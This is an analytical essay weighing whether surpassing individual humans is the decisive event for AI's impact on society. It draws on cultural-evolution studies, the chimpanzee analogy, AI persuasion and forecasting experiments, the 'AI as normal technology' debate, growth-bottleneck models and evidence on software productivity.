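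Vaesen and colleagues doubt that even the positive results support Henrich's mechanism. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time ironworker will master harder techniques than an occasional one. Neither positive study accounted for this. They also reject the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In small societies children learn largely from their parents, and in simulations with only that kind of learning, skill doesn't depend on population size.

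The outcome of this argument matters little for the better-than-human model, because specialisation, hunger and mobility, like population size, are not differences in individual cleverness. The critics have weakened the claim that population size alone drives technology, but toolkits still vary a great deal between societies whose members have much the same brains. These studies can't be used to estimate how much cleverer members would change a society, for the same reason that history can't.

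### Paper planes

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of population size from the effects of specialisation and hunger. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues had 543 students make paper planes and measured how far the planes flew. Some students worked alone and built eight planes each. The rest formed chains of eight generations and built one plane each, after looking at one, two or four planes from the previous generation. The average viewing time per plane was the same in every condition.

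The larger groups had some of the advantages that the theory predicts. Their planes varied more, and the best plane in their first generation flew further. But they did not build on this. From the first generation to the last, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres when students saw one plane. It rose by 0.22 metres when they saw two and fell by 0.23 metres when they saw four, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Students working alone gained 1.38 metres, though they had eight attempts. Students in larger groups copied less faithfully, and Fay and colleagues suspect that keeping track of several planes overloaded their working memory.

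Earlier experiments had conflicting results. In one, larger groups made better virtual fishing nets and arrowheads, and in another, access to more demonstrators helped people keep up their skill at image editing and tying knots. An earlier paper-plane study and a study of folk tales found no benefit. In both experiments that found a benefit, participants could pick out the best performer and ignore the others, which Fay and colleagues deliberately prevented. *Complexity and technological evolution* adds that the fishing-net experiment tested whether groups could maintain a complex technology, not whether they could make one more complex.

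Real societies have many ways of ignoring the others. A student of aircraft design reads a textbook and doesn't have to inspect every aircraft ever built. If the memory explanation is right, extra people help when teachers, markets or reputations sort their ideas first. (It is also some distance from undergraduates folding paper to an aerospace industry.)

### The chimpanzee comparison

The best reason to treat individual minds as central is that chimpanzees have no civilisation. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the usual version of the argument, which is that humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and humans control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky used the comparison this way in a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet.

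On this view, a certain amount of individual intelligence makes culture possible. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans have been to the Moon while chimpanzees use sticks and stones. A similar step beyond humans might have an equally dramatic effect.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) thinks the analogy is deceptive. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and can beat them at some video games, including ones with complex mazes. According to his summary of the research, the individual differences that matter are that humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate unusually well within their own groups.

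These differences eventually led to symbolic language and to technology that each generation improves. Vinding calls both zero-to-one changes, meaning they took humans from having none of something to having some. Such a change can happen only once. Humans already have physics, for example, so a cleverer machine could improve it but couldn't repeat the step from no physics to some. He adds that the leap happened between early humans and modern ones, through thousands of years of culture. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn mathematics, but nobody could teach it to them.

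The timing is a problem for anyone who thinks a larger brain was enough. But Vinding's three individual differences are all differences between minds. A person can learn physics if they grow up in a modern society but couldn't have in the Stone Age, while a chimpanzee can't learn it in either setting. So the right kind of mind and an accumulated culture are both necessary, and anyone who accepts this gives Vinding's opponents much of what they need.

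Henrich's formula shows how a modest difference between minds could have such a large effect. In a group of 100 learners, if the typical copy falls short by 5.5 times β, the best person's skill declines by about 0.3β in each generation, and nothing complicated survives for long. If it falls short by 5 times β, skill rises by about 0.2β in each generation and keeps rising. In this example, a 9% improvement in how well individuals learn is enough to make cumulative culture possible.

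This also supports part of Vinding's answer, because a group needs to cross from decline to growth only once. But if the shortfall drops by the same amount again, to 4.5 times β, skill rises almost four times as fast as at 5 times β. A later improvement in individual minds might therefore matter a great deal without being a zero-to-one change. The formula depends on assumptions about copying that Vaesen and colleagues reject, so this only shows that such an effect is possible.

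*Animal and human innovation* reports Muthukrishna and Henrich's view that the human brain is so large partly because of feedback between social life and culture. If they are right, culture was a cause of the large brain as well as a result of it, so the large brain may not have come first.

Vinding's answer works better against the claim that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to people as politics is to a chimpanzee. He quotes Hanson, who replied to a similar comparison with goldfish that they can't understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly, and can use physics to calculate how much computing a machine built around a star could do. But understanding a mind in general isn't enough to predict its particular choices. A beginner who knows all the rules of chess may still be unable to predict how a computer will win.

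Vinding also questions the idea that the village idiot and Einstein are close together in intelligence and that machines will soon be far above both. In chess, an early beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Estimates put the best possible player at around 3600. The gap between the beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and the best possible player. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating Garry Kasparov in 1997.

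Chess is a poor guide to how far machines could surpass humans in general, because even a perfect player can't do better than win, while science has no obvious limit of this kind. Chess does show that machines may need decades to progress from the level of the weakest humans to that of the strongest.

### Machines as members of a society

Machines could still change the world quickly. If societies owe their abilities to large populations, communication and inherited knowledge, machines can have those as well. Bryson (2019), in *The Past Decade and Future of AI's Impact on Society*, explains human technology similarly. People search for solutions in parallel and share what they find through language. Computers add to the search, and machine learning can also mine the discoveries humans have already made.

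Bryson expected the gains from mining to level off soon, once people and machines shared a boundary of knowledge. But machines that reach the boundary can help extend it. The number of possibilities to search is the harder limit. An agent with 100 possible actions has 10,000 two-step plans and a million three-step plans. Running twice as many computations at once takes twice the space and energy.

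Machines also have an advantage that no human society has had, because developers can copy an AI model exactly, including everything it has learned. Children have to learn to read even if their parents can. In Henrich's formula, exact copying makes α zero, so a machine society needn't lose a skill because it is too small. But exact copies don't vary, and a million copies that all try the same thing learn little more than one does. In the formula, this makes β zero as well, so there is no improvement however large N becomes.

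Vinding argues that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as energy and hardware production. He thinks AI might come to dominate the world only gradually, over decades or even centuries. He may be right, but he can't infer this from the history of brains, because no earlier society could copy its best engineer. How quickly a society of machines learned would depend partly on how varied its experiments were and how long each one took. A computer can check some proofs in seconds, but a drug trial can take years.

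## Humans using AI as the standard of comparison

If people owe most of their abilities to tools and organisations, then AI, as one of their tools, makes them more capable too. This is a second reason to doubt that the individual human is the right benchmark. A crane can lift more than any builder, but builders did not lose power to cranes, because builders operate them. By the same reasoning, an AI system should be compared with a person or team that also has AI.

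### Power through tools

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but stayed under human control. They think intelligence is the wrong property to study. What matters to them is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Their argument has four steps:

1. The impact of a technology depends on how it changes people's power.
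2. Human power has grown through tools, and not through better brains.
3. AI is a tool of this kind.
4. A machine that beats an unaided human therefore need not gain power over humans who use AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help, since people can "subsume other intelligences into [their] own".

The conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that people stay in command of the tool and add something to it. Suppose an AI system scores 90 on some task and a person scores 60. A person in command of the system can accept its answer, so the pair can always score at least 90. But if the person only ever accepts the answer, "a human using AI" scores exactly 90, the same as the AI system alone.

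The owner may still have plenty of power. But staying in command by reviewing every decision makes a firm slower than a competitor that doesn't. The delay is worthwhile if the reviews catch mistakes. If they stop catching any, competition favours firms that drop them. People are therefore most likely to stay in command while they still contribute something.

AI agents can also use tools, such as search engines, calculators and other AI models, so humans with tools should be compared with AI agents with tools.

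### The claim that there is little room above trained humans

Kapoor and Narayanan also make an empirical claim that could be true whether or not humans control the AI. They think there are few real-world cognitive tasks in which AI can "blow past human performance" as it did in chess. In many other tasks, they say, much of the error can't be eliminated because the world is partly random, and trained humans are already close to the lowest possible error.

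Forecasting shows what this means. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance q, given everything that anyone could know, and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Skill can reduce only the first part. If q is 0.7 and the forecaster says 0.6, the expected score is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would get 0.21, which is less than 5% better.

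However, nobody knows q for an election, so we can't calculate how close humans are to the limit. We would find out that they are not close if someone beat them.

Kapoor and Narayanan made two predictions that could be proven wrong, which Scott Alexander quotes in full in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". A machine could therefore beat a lone expert at a related task without disproving either prediction.

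### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a human or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral subject.

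The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. Later, 43 of them returned for a second attempt after eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations.

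| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement relative to control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row compares the coached debaters with AI in the same experiment. On that basis, the lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

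In the main analysis of the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. This is strong evidence against a ceiling on persuasion near the level of trained humans, at least in typed conversations about policy. AI shifted people's views about 40% more than the best group of humans did.

The reason for the AI systems' lead is more favourable to Kapoor and Narayanan. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, this number predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of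 accurate claims did.

So AI won largely because it could deliver more material. A simple tool, such as a file of prepared arguments to paste into the chat, might remove much of that advantage. The experimenters disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out, and acknowledge this may have slowed the humans. The human persuaders also worked alone. The experiments therefore didn't test the teams or the simple tools in the prediction.

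The fourth experiment came closer to testing whether people can be persuaded to act against their self-interest. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to control, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Donating cost participants money, but they may have wanted to help a child, so this is still different from persuading them to hand over their savings to a fraudster.

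AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. By then, the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The fourth experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

The prediction about self-interest has therefore not been refuted, mainly because nobody has tested it as stated. The reasoning behind it is weaker, because faster typing would not have helped AI so much if trained humans had been near the limit of persuasion.

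The results also illustrate the difference between ability and power, since a system can out-persuade a canvasser while other people gain the power. Hackenburg and colleagues think the consequences are hard to predict. Influence could go to the campaigns and companies that can use the best systems, or to the developers who decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap and widely available persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

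### Forecasting

The forecasting prediction is easier to test because forecasters already compete under fixed rules. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading bots on 99 questions. The teams were only statistical groupings, and each team's forecast was a median or an average of its members' forecasts.

The bots scored 1.25 points below the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. They had been 20 points behind in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. On yes-or-no questions, the bots' deficit shrank from 14.8 points to 2.5. This means they typically gave the actual outcome about 14% less probability than the professionals did in the earlier comparison,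 and about 2.5% less in the later one.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported similar results. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the median of superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. One system ranked above that median on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. It planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

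The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which humans and bots compete directly. Humans took the top two places in the spring of 2026. Alexander reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. A bot won it on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The winning bot's developer said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

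| Contest | Human side | Result | Does it meet the terms of the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus professionals against bots, early 2026 | Combined forecast of ten professionals | Professionals slightly ahead, within the margin of error | Closest match, though the questions covered many subjects |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Median superforecaster, extrapolated from 2024 | Roughly level | Partly, because the human figures are old |
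| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Individual entrants | Bots first, second and fifth | Weakly, because the entrants were not a team and not necessarily the world's best |

None of these contests shows AI meaningfully outperforming a team of trained humans at geopolitics. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, only "soon-to-be falsified" is defensible so far. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect parity if humans were near the limit, but a steadily improving machine would also reach parity on its way past humans.

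The next few forecasting results should help distinguish these explanations. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench and the language model GPT-4.5 had 0.101. If AI systems level off at about the superforecasters' accuracy, the claim about irreducible error will look much more plausible. If they become much more accurate than that, humans cannot have been near the limit. Alexander, who generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, calls this a great test case and expects a decisive answer within two years.

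Existing contests may also make AI look better than it is. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. These are more useful for policy than plain forecasts, since a government wants to know what will happen if it passes a law. AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article thought top superforecasters were still better than AI at answering them.

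A machine that is no more accurate than the best human forecasters can still greatly increase how much good forecasting a society does, and comparing accuracy alone misses this. Alexander asked one AI forecaster for the chance that American rates of respiratory infection would halve by 2040. It gave 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. Another gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. Hiring human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, so hardly anyone would do it to check a news story.

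### What people still add

Chess has the longest record on whether humans with AI do better than AI alone. The computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust. So for several years, machines could beat the best unaided humans but were weaker than humans using machines. As chess programs improved, the human contribution became much smaller.

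*AI is Not Normal Technology* uses chess to warn that Kapoor and Narayanan's argument may weaken over time. The history of chess shows that a partnership between a person and a program can be superior for a while without staying superior, although chess is an unusually closed game, and a person advising a company may know things that no program has access to.

A weaker partner can improve a stronger one if they make different mistakes. Suppose a person and a machine each estimate the same quantity, with errors that average zero. Let σ_M and σ_H be the typical sizes of the machine's and the person's errors, and let ρ be the correlation between them. A well-chosen weighted average beats the machine alone whenever

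ρ < σ_M / σ_H

If the person's errors are typically 1.25 times as large as the machine's, the person can improve the machine's estimate as long as the correlation between the two sets of errors is below 0.8. If the person's errors are twice as large, the correlation must be below 0.5.

The weights have to be right, though. A simple average of the two estimates beats the machine in the first case only if the correlation is below 0.575. In the second case it has to be below −0.25, so the two must tend to err in opposite directions. Giving equal weight to a person who is much less accurate than the machine will usually make the combined estimate worse than the machine's alone.

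In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found something similar. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform the stronger partner when that was the human, and to fall short when it was the AI. It also did better at creating content than at making decisions. The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, so they are weak evidence about current systems. Their pattern is still a problem for the premise that people both command the tool and add to it, because a person who overrides a better decision-maker is in command but may make the decision worse.

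Recent forecasting results fit the same logic. In Metaculus's 2026 comparison, small teams of two to ten bots did somewhat better than the best single bot, though the differences were noisy. Adding many more bots made the combined forecast worse because the added bots were less skilled. These teams contained only bots, but a human who joins one must also be reasonably accurate or know something different.

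Human forecasters in these contests now use AI too. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. The forecaster now asks how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, treats his company's AI as another professional who helps him improve his predictions, and thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this long-term advantage properly.

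Kapoor and Narayanan have since clarified their position more than they have retreated from it. In September 2025 they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to answer common misunderstandings, and they are expanding the argument into a book. In a May 2026 essay they separated two parts of their case. They expect gradual economic effects because they expect adoption to be slow. Their view of misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and they acknowledge that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything. The comparison with humans using AI works well for misuse, because attackers and defenders both have AI.

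That month, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues also examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had not clearly explained what counted as human intervention. Without that explanation, nobody can tell how much of the result to credit to the people involved. But they accepted the mounting evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help.

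If that continues, humans may have to stay in command without contributing much, as people sometimes do. The owner of an airline, for example, doesn't need to fly better than the pilots. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and much less from clever reasoning. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between intelligence and power, but it doesn't guarantee that humans will keep power. People can give authority and trust to a machine, and they have more reason to do so once they notice that their own corrections make its decisions worse.

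## Whether passing the human level is the decisive event

The better-than-human model predicts that passing the human level will transform society, whoever controls the machines. That depends on what is holding progress back now. If the main obstacle is the quality of human thinking, machines that think better will remove it and progress will speed up enormously. But if there are many obstacles, better thinking may remove only one of them.

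### Two models of what limits growth

Vinding separated individual cognitive ability from the wider ability to achieve goals, and also described two very simple models of growth. In Model 1, human cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck (an input that limits total output however much the others improve). In Model 2, it is one of many bottlenecks, including energy, mines, scientific instruments and the machines that make other machines. The models lead to different answers to three questions.

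| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the ability to achieve goals comes from individual cognitive ability? | A very large part | A fairly modest part |
| How much do human cognitive abilities limit growth? | They are by far the main bottleneck | They are a significant bottleneck among many others |
| How suddenly will machines surpass the human abilities that matter most for growth? | Perhaps in months or weeks | Over many decades or even centuries |

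Vinding contrasts two models by imagining the world in about 2040. In Model 1, AI systems have surpassed virtually all human cognitive abilities and keep improving themselves, so the economy doubles in months or weeks. In Model 2, machines have also become much better at thinking, but growth continues roughly on trend because other bottlenecks remain.

He presents the models as two ends of a spectrum, with Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom near Model 1, and Chollet and the economist Bryan Caplan near Model 2. Hanson is harder to place, because he doubts that a single self-improving system will take off but still thinks an economy of many AI systems could grow explosively.

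Vinding prefers Model 2. People have used tools to make better tools for centuries, so self-improvement is not new for our tools as a whole. Computers have been vastly superhuman at arithmetic and memory for decades, and engineers have used them to design new technology, including better computers. If thinking were the main bottleneck, he would expect growth to have sped up over that time, but he believes it has slowed.

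One reply is that the answers in each column don't have to go together. Even if thinking is only one bottleneck and machines overtake people gradually, growth could still explode once machines can do everything that growth requires. Vinding accepts that Model 2 doesn't rule out much faster growth, but he thinks it makes an explosion much less likely.

The history of computers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because machines that do some of the work may have little effect on growth even if machines that did all of it would transform the economy.

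### The last tasks

Suppose a machine does a share s of the work on a project k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a project takes people 100 days and a machine does 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster, that part takes 0.9 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the whole project takes 10.9 days, only about nine times faster than before.

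| Share of the work the machine does | Speed-up if it is 100 times faster | Speed-up if it is a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Both sides can use this table. A defender of Model 2 can point out that once a machine does 90% of the work a hundred times faster, making it another ten thousand times faster adds almost nothing. A defender of Model 1 can point out that automating the last 1% of the work doubles the overall speed in the middle column and multiplies it by ten thousand in the right-hand one. We should therefore expect decades of disappointing results from partial automation whether or not an explosion is coming.

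There may be a threshold at full automation, when machines can do every task needed for production and research, including physical tasks. A machine that out-thinks everyone but can't pour concrete or run a clinical trial would not make those slow tasks any faster. Machines could cross this threshold without being better than people at anything, if they did every necessary job as well as an ordinary worker and more cheaply. Factories could then build more of them, whereas a new human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train.

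Full automation is in a sense still a comparison with humans, as a defender of the better-than-human model could object, but the comparison is between machines and the whole workforce, one task at a time. Firms can also eliminate a task without building a machine that matches people at it, as when push buttons replaced lift attendants.

### How easily tasks replace one another

Amdahl's law treats the slow tasks as unavoidable, but people can often work around a scarce task to some extent. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, allow for this by treating output as a combination of many tasks:

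Y = A × (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with i running from 0 to 1

The symbols mean the following:

- Y is total output.
- A is the general level of technology.
- X_i is the amount of task i that gets done. People do it until someone automates it, and machines do it afterwards.
- ρ determines how easily tasks replace one another.

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how much people switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, people use about 5% more of it relative to the other.

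When σ is below one, scarce tasks dominate. As machines make some tasks cheaper, people use more of them, but not enough to make up for the lower price, so their share of spending shrinks. The scarce tasks take a growing share and limit total output, a version of Baumol's cost disease. When σ is above one, the abundant tasks dominate.

Aghion and colleagues think an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one is the natural case. If σ were above one in research, human researchers would not be essential, and accumulating machines would be enough to cause explosive growth, even without further automation.

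The next table shows how much total output rises when machines do a hundred times as much of some tasks and the amount of every other task stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 9 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 63 times | 95 times | 100 times |
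| 2 | 30 times | 83 times | 98 times | 100 times |

(An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same numbers as Amdahl's law.)

The lower the elasticity, the less partial automation achieves and the more the last tasks matter. Strong bottlenecks therefore make the threshold sharper, provided that machines can eventually do every task. If the elasticity is one or more, most of the gain comes before the last tasks are automated. Aghion and colleagues show that when it is exactly one, growth can explode once machines do a large enough share of the tasks, even if they never do them all.

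The elasticity probably isn't fixed, either. When one task delays everything else, people can make a lot of money by finding a way around it. Video calls have replaced many business flights, for example, though they can't replace a house. So tasks are probably easier to replace over twenty years than over one.

Economic growth might not speed up even when machines do nearly all tasks. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, with an elasticity of 0.5, firms automate a constant 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and growth settles at about 2% a year. That rate of automation is enough because the same number of people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. After about 460 years, machines do 99% of the tasks, and the economy is still growing at about 2% a year.

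If machines take over the last task as well, the equation simplifies to

Y = A × K

where K is the stock of machines and other capital. The number of workers no longer limits output, and the economy can make more machines. If technology also keeps improving, the growth rate itself rises. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth*, this is the kind of model behind two projections of explosive growth, one by Tom Davidson and one by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

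Even full automation might not be enough. Aghion and colleagues note that the fastest computers of 2016 did roughly a hundred billion times as many operations per second as those of the Second World War, while power plants became only modestly more efficient. Carnot's theorem limits how much heat an engine can turn into useful work, however clever its designer. New ideas may also become harder for both machines and people to find.

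A defender of Model 1 could best reply that a superintelligence would quickly discover how to speed up the physical tasks. Aghion and colleagues give an equation for this case, in which output explodes. But the equation assumes that enough thinking can overcome every physical constraint, which is the point in dispute, and they give reasons to doubt it. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, similarly argues that predictions of runaway machine intelligence rest on growth assumptions with too little support.

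### Evidence from software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI already does much of the work and developers leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Current developers who appear not to use AI would have been a less reliable comparison, since many of them may use it privately.

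The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, later agents edit files while the developer watches, and the newest agents can work on a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
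| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage between writing code and publishing a program. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, much of it human. Their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between that output and the further effort. At that elasticity, if the previous stage's output has a weight of 90% in the next stage and the effort there stays the same, even an unlimited supply of that output would raise the next stage's output to only about 2.2 times its original level.

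This suggests that where in the process a tool is used can matter more than how powerful it is. For example, a modest improvement in deciding what to release could benefit finished software more than a huge improvement in typing.

However, the elasticity estimate depends on the model being right. AI may write longer code than people do for the same job, so 17 times as many lines need not mean 17 times as much work. Counting releases also ignores their size, since one release may contain a single new feature and another fifty. The estimate shows how strong the bottlenecks would have to be to produce this pattern, but it doesn't prove that bottlenecks caused it.

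App stores provide a separate check. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces and found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025, though one changed little. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any marketplace. The additional apps may be poor, or good apps may need more time to find users. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which is a large part of the industry.

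*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one company with several hundred engineers that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. The company put no limits on their use of commercial AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

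AI probably caused only part of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, adjusting for changes that affected everyone, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

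The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

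Despite this, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. That is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though some faults may take years to cause trouble. The case also shows that today's bottlenecks may not last. Human review was about to seriously limit output, and within months the company had handed much of that work to machines. But nobody measured how much the extra code accomplished, so the bottleneck may have moved to another stage, such as deciding what to build or persuading customers to use it.

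### From a capability to its use

Software developers can try a new AI tool on the day it comes out, but most industries move more slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from a new capability to its social effects into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, gives an example from law. Training a better language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Kapoor and Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, when people change how they work to suit the technology.

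Each stage has its own speed limit. An interviewee told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that the pace of adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models. When factories adopted electricity, for example, owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, once they had put small motors on individual machines and rearranged the factory floor around them.

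On this account, passing the human level would happen in the first stage, and its main effects would arrive gradually over decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the claim to self-improving AI, arguing that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when they develop it.

This is a good reason not to date a transformation from a test score, but it is less convincing as a forecast of how long the delay will last. Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI system could help a firm reorganise by connecting its own software to the firm's records, training the staff and working out which procedures to change. A system that can do a whole job may also require less reorganisation than one that does a tenth of it, because a manager can give it the same instructions they would give a new employee.

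New firms can avoid much of the delay as well. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code collections started since 2022. In older ones, the increase was about 12% and not clearly different from zero. Old systems do slow adoption, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect, but competitors without old systems can overtake the firms that have them. (The newer code also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.)

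AI companies face the shortest delay in adopting new models, because they can use one model to help build the next without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change. If AI's most important effect is on AI research, slow adoption elsewhere does little to delay that effect.

Programmers have adopted AI quickly. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of the Python functions produced in the United States. The first widely adopted AI coding assistant had appeared only in June 2022. Still, the small increase in releases shows that people can adopt a tool quickly without finishing much more work.

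The argument from slow diffusion is also only about timing. If machines could do every necessary task, the result might be just as strange whether society took three years or thirty to let them do so.

### Robots and physical limits

Physical work is harder to speed up than paperwork. Of the bottlenecks Vinding expects to remain, he thinks hardware is especially hard to overcome, because existing hardware largely limits the production of more. A chip factory needs extremely precise machines, which other factories must build first. When a technology is already close to its physical limits, producers can expand only by building more of the same equipment.

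One answer is that it could be enough for robots to dig more mines and build more factories, even if each factory were no more efficient than today's. Human labour now limits how fast this can happen, because people take a long time to train and work only about eight hours a day. A factory might produce a skilled robot in days, and investors could pay for as many as they liked.

Vinding replies that machines have been taking over physical work for a long time without causing explosive growth. The number of robots in use has grown about 12% a year, and he expects robots to keep improving task by task, with no sudden jump in how fast companies build them. His critics think this figure is misleading because it covers industrial robots that do a narrow range of jobs. Demand for a general-purpose robot could rise very quickly once it became cheaper than a worker, much as demand for personal computers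 did once they became better than older office equipment.

Growth of twelve per cent a year is already fast by most standards, since it doubles the number of robots in about six years. Doubling the economy every year would be much harder. Robots would have to do nearly all the work of mining, refining, generating power and building more robots. If any essential step still needed people, the supply of people would limit growth in the rest.

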